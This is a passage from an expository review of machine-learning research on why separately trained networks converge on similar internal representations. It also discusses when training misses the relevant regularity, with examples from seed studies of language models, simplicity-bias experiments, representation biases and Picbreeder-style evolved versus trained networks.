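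Models trained on data that never related the Americas to the rest of the world formed two separate maps. Later training on the missing relations blended the maps without properly joining them, and accuracy on mixed questions stayed around 11%. Training the models to imitate one that had seen all the relations from the beginning raised their accuracy. The network could therefore hold a joint map, but gradient descent on the missing relations didn't find it from where the earlier training had left off.

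This is strong evidence that training does not reliably erase the effects of its history. It is also a problem for the data account, because every model in the main experiment saw statements relating all parts of the world, yet most failed to learn a map that supported the new task. The models were small and the world was artificial, but when Yang and Park copied deep-layer representations between differently seeded runs of a language model with 160 million parameters, accuracy on unseen two-step questions rose from 26% to 40%.

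### Different seeds of the same language model

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and compared ten seeds at each size. Accuracy was generally stable across seeds. So was the rate at which the hidden layers came to encode information such as parts of speech. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs had sudden jumps in loss and ended up clearly worse.

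Models trained from different seeds agreed less well on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models would give the same answer 25% of the time by chance, a score of 0.5 means they agree on about 62% of questions. The tests of the hidden layers measured how much information each model encoded, so two models could get the same result even if their representations had different geometry.

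Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the same models to track how differences between seeds changed during training. Predictions from models with different seeds became more similar until about step 256, while the models were learning how common each word is. The predictions then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as the models began to use context. After that, the larger models' predictions slowly became more similar across seeds again, but the smallest models' predictions ended about as far apart as they had begun. Predictions of rare words remained especially different.

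The loss fell throughout, so the runs were all approaching the same target distribution even as they moved apart from each other. The path account can explain the early agreement, because all the runs learn the simplest statistics first. The later recovery in larger models supports Huh and colleagues' suggestion that greater capacity helps networks converge. Both the path account and the data account allow rare words to vary more, since the training text contains less information about them.

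*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares internal maps of a small language model trained with four different seeds and finds the same large-scale organisation in all of them. One structure, associated with spacing, developed differently in two of the runs.

The order of the data may matter as much as the starting weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracks how much different kinds of text contribute during training. In runs that varied data order and starting weights separately, data order seemed to cause somewhat more variation. Data order determines the gradient noise, so this is weak evidence against treating that noise as secondary.

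### The data's share and the optimiser's

Two networks can have similar representations even before training. In a wide layer with random weights, the similarity between two inputs is an average over many units, so it is nearly the same in two such layers with different seeds. Simon and colleagues cite this as one proven source of convergence. Comparisons between trained networks should therefore include untrained ones, because some of the similarity may come from the architecture rather than from training.

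Beyond this baseline, the data probably account for most of the agreement. Vision and language models share broad categories, and models trained on the same kind of data also share much of the finer structure. Simon and colleagues also consider SGD's implicit bias the proven cause in deep linear networks, but think that structure in the data, of the kind Karkada and colleagues study, is the more likely cause elsewhere. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the measured agreement also depends on the inputs used for the comparison, so the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain it alone.

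The optimiser and the starting point affect how completely a network captures the structure in its data. This influence accounts for a smaller share of the measured similarity, but in the city experiment it made the difference between 7% and 50% accuracy on the same task. In the experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, networks trained with SGD and with the simplified Muon also learned different shared layers from the same data.

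These shares are rough because the large comparisons use existing models that differ in many ways, and the controlled experiments use small models. Training one architecture on the same data with several optimisers, and many seeds for each, would give a better estimate. If two SGD runs were no more alike than an SGD run and an Adam run, the choice of optimiser would have little effect on the representation.

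## When learned features miss the regularity that matters

An explanation of why networks learn real regularities should also predict when they fail to. Most of the accounts describe a preference for strong early patterns, flat regions or large volumes, which helps only if it also favours the true regularity. For example, when a bright pixel revealed the label of a handwritten digit, SGD learned the pixel before the shape.

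### A simple feature crowds out the others

Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but fails elsewhere. For example, a classifier that tells swans from bears by colour misclassifies polar bears. It is hard to know which features a network could have used in real photographs, so Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets where they controlled which features were available.

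Each example in one dataset had 50 coordinates, any one of which predicted the label perfectly. A single threshold separated the two classes along the first coordinate. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so a classifier needed four thresholds. To find out which coordinates a trained network used, the researchers shuffled some of them between examples, which broke their link to the label. Shuffling the first coordinate reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others left it unchanged. Yet the same networks learned the bands and reached 100% accuracy when the first coordinate was missing.

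The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues joined handwritten digits to CIFAR10 photographs, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it could not use the digit.

A classifier that combined all 50 coordinates would have a margin about seven times as wide as one that used a single coordinate, because the margin grows with the square root of the number of coordinates used. The trained networks had the narrower margin, so a small change to one coordinate could flip their answers.

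The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. In another dataset, the simple coordinate was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so a classifier using it alone could be at most 95% accurate. The other coordinates, now with seven bands, still predicted every label. The networks got about 95% of new examples right, but their training accuracy was as high as 99.9%, so they must have memorised most of the uninformative examples instead of learning the bands.

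### What shortcuts imply for the accounts

The path account predicts the first of these results. A coordinate with three bands might always be 0 in one class and be −1 or 1, equally often, in the other. Its average is then 0 in both classes, so it has no correlation with the label and gives almost no signal in the first steps of training. The simple coordinate gives a strong signal, and the network soon uses it to fit every label, which leaves little gradient for learning the banded one. Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, but only for a few steps of training. With d coordinates, the weights on the simple one are by then roughly √d times as large as those on the banded one.

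The narrow margin is harder to reconcile with the claim that long training widens the margin. The two don't contradict each other, because the theorem for nonlinear networks guarantees convergence only to a stationary point, and convergence can be extremely slow. But the narrow margin suggests that we can learn little from the theorem about the features of networks trained for a realistic time.

The second dataset is also hard to explain with the path account, in which each new feature fits the error left by earlier ones. The bands would have fitted that error perfectly. The networks may have missed them because the bands have no simple correlation with the remaining error either, while chance patterns in a few examples give an immediate signal. Random labels had a similar early advantage in modular addition.

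The volume account predicts a preference for the simple coordinate when all the coordinates are equally accurate, but the opposite preference on the second dataset, given enough data. Using only the simple coordinate adds 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.069, to the average loss. Suppose learning the bands raises the learning coefficient by 10. By the free-energy formula, the two solutions are then equally probable at about 1,000 examples. At 10,000, the banded solution's free energy is lower by about 600, so it is overwhelmingly more probable. Memorising hundreds of uninformative examples instead would probably constrain even more parameters. The coefficient of 10 is only illustrative, but the network's failure to switch to the bands is evidence against the idea that training samples solutions in proportion to their volume.

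Networks switch with more data in some settings, including the benchmark that Marty and colleagues used. The researchers also identify cases where limiting the data helps by keeping the network from learning complex cues that are unreliable.

The annealing and hidden-penalty accounts don't clearly predict which coordinate the networks should rely on, but both imply that the learning rate and batch size should matter. Shah and colleagues varied both, along with momentum and weight decay, and found no setting that solved the problem in the second dataset. They caution that some other variant of SGD might solve it. The strong form of the data account fits these results worst, since the data contained 49 perfect regularities that had no effect on the networks' answers.

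Separately trained networks also learned the same shortcut. Combining several of them didn't remove it, and a small input change that fooled one architecture typically fooled the others. Agreement between networks is therefore poor evidence that they have learned the right feature.

Later work extends the result to more realistic images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, found that networks trained on two photographic datasets depended on only a few directions in the input. They then trained more networks on features the earlier ones had not used, and the combined networks were much more robust to random noise. Another remedy, described in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023), suppresses the features that early layers learn quickly. A simple feature may be the best one available, so the method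 uses generalisation error to decide how much to suppress.

### Easy features dominate the representation

Even when a network learns both an easy and a hard feature, the easy one can take up much more of the representation. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, 2024). In one of them, a network was trained to output two properties of the same input, one linear and one highly nonlinear. Its outputs for both were perfectly accurate on new inputs. In its last hidden layer, however, the linear property explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one only about 5%, although the network read out both in the same way.

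Part of the reason is that the network learned the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature before adding the easy one narrowed the gap. The other part is that hidden units can encode a nonlinear feature in several incompatible ways. XOR, for example, is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One pair of hidden units could detect "only the first" and "only the second", while another pair could detect "at least one" and "both". The first pair can't distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1), and the second can't distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0), so neither code can be converted into the other. A network that mixes such codes spreads the hard feature over more dimensions.

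A feature's share of the variance affects the similarity measures used to compare separately trained networks. In the usual linear form of CKA, if the features are uncorrelated, a feature shared by two networks contributes roughly the product of its shares of the variance in each. A feature with 50% of the variance in both networks contributes 0.25, a hundred times as much as one with 5%, which contributes 0.0025. In the experiments that Lampinen and colleagues review, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on the same hard task didn't look particularly similar to each other.

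Two networks may therefore score as highly similar only because they share the easiest features, and networks that compute the same things can still score low. Lampinen and colleagues suggest shared easy features as one explanation for the convergence observed between models. The other explanation is that real constraints on learning push models towards the same solutions. The finding that vision and language models agree on broad categories but not on the order within them fits the first explanation, though the two kinds of model also receive different information.

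The path account predicted the effect of learning order, which counts against any account in which the result of training doesn't depend on its history, including annealing that reaches equilibrium. The hidden-penalty account is compatible with the effect, because gradient noise may fade before the penalty has rearranged the layer. The data account can explain why common features take up more room, which the experiments also found, but not why the order of training matters when the final task is the same.

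### The same picture from two different networks

Kumar and colleagues found that two networks in the Picbreeder comparison drew the same skull in very different ways. They use this finding to support the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which concerns networks trained towards a fixed objective. "Fractured" means that separate mechanisms handle what should be one concept, such as the two sides of a symmetric face. "Entangled" means that these mechanisms also affect things that should be independent. The opposite, and the ideal, is a unified factored representation, in which each concept has one mechanism that can vary without disturbing the rest.

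Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast in the butterfly and apple networks. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem from side to side, while weights in the trained network often change the stem, body and colour together. Networks with only ReLU units were also disorderly. The trained network might still contain tidy features spread across many units. To test this, they examined the principal components of each layer and moved the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disorderly, and the evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways.

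They attribute the difference mainly to the path each network took to the image. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between steps 20 and 36, and a face-like pattern came before anything resembling a skull, so later changes built on both. The other network was trained directly on the final image. Evolution alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because in earlier work by Woolley and Stanley, the same evolutionary algorithm produced bloated networks when it had to match a fixed picture.

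Kumar and colleagues call their method SGD, but they used all 65,536 pixels at every step, so the comparison had no gradient noise and can't test its effect. The annealing account and the batch-noise part of the hidden-penalty account therefore make no prediction about these runs. The path account predicts that different routes can lead to different representations, but it doesn't explain why the direct route missed something as simple as symmetry. The result is hardest to explain on the strong data account, because the symmetry was in the training data.

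It is also debatable whether the evolved representation is better. Both networks draw the skull equally well, and a single picture contains no information about how a jaw should move. Kumar and colleagues argue that the evolved network would be a better basis for learning related pictures, but they infer this from changing its weights, not from training it further. They also analysed only three images in depth, a small sample given that *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) used 9,758 published Picbreeder images.

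### Can gradient descent find the tidy version?

Two replies suggest that it sometimes can. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, randomised most of its remaining weights and trained it with Adam. Some of the hidden patterns became symmetric. They also trained a dense network and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343 and made the remaining patterns more orderly.

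To measure this, they changed one weight at a time and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. Their method scored better than three standard ways of removing weights, which all scored zero. For each picture, the scores peaked at a particular number of layers and fell with more or fewer. This suggests that the architecture matters as well as the path, although the result depends on the vision-language model's answers.

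Do and colleagues argue that tidy solutions are rare because they take up little of parameter space. They derive an upper bound on the share of well-fitting parameter settings that are tidy. For a three-layer network and a picture made from three basic parts, the bound is about 0.0007 at a width of 10 and 0.0001 at a width of 20. On this view, simple functions may fill a lot of parameter space, but most of the networks that compute them are messy inside, so the volume account is consistent with the trained skull.

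The formal argument is weaker than the idea behind it. Do and colleagues define a tidy network as one in which each unit has only a few nonzero incoming weights. For a dense network to be tidy, most of its weights would have to be exactly zero, and such settings have zero volume. They also claim that nearly all solutions are tidy at the ideal size, which an upper bound can't establish. Their claim that tidy solutions are flatter would give gradient noise a role, but gradient noise had no role in the original comparison.

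Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the objective instead. Two of them had helped propose the original hypothesis. They trained a second network to compress the main network's hidden activity. In one version, it had to compress each unit's pattern over the whole butterfly into two numbers. The new objective penalized the main network for patterns that the second couldn't reconstruct. In successful runs, the main network's hidden patterns became more symmetric, but the results varied with the random seed, and the network reproduced the butterfly's body slightly less accurately.

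They also tested the penalty on division modulo 97, training on half of the 9,312 possible problems. With weight decay alone, a small transformer typically needed 98,000 steps to generalise to the rest. Adding the most effective version of the penalty, which acted on attention, reduced this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the same version reduced it from about 1.26 million steps to 11,000, although two of the eight runs didn't generalise within four million steps. The version that acted on individual hidden units, as in the butterfly experiment, succeeded in only one of eight runs without weight decay.

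Gradient descent can therefore find more regular representations without an open-ended search if the objective rewards them, at least in small networks. This is consistent with the weaker data account, in which the data and explicit penalties together shape the features, and counts against the idea that fitting the data is enough.

The evidence from large language models is mixed. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed on the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got such sums right, but we can't tell from its answers whether it uses one mechanism or many. Sheppard and colleagues cite orderly internal structures for days of the week and colours as evidence of good representations. They also cite an 18.3% drop in how well GPT-5 followed instructions when they were reworded without changing their meaning. They suggest that models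 may represent common topics in a unified way and rare ones in fragments. Comparing one model's hidden activity on common and rare topics would test this more directly than comparing its answers.
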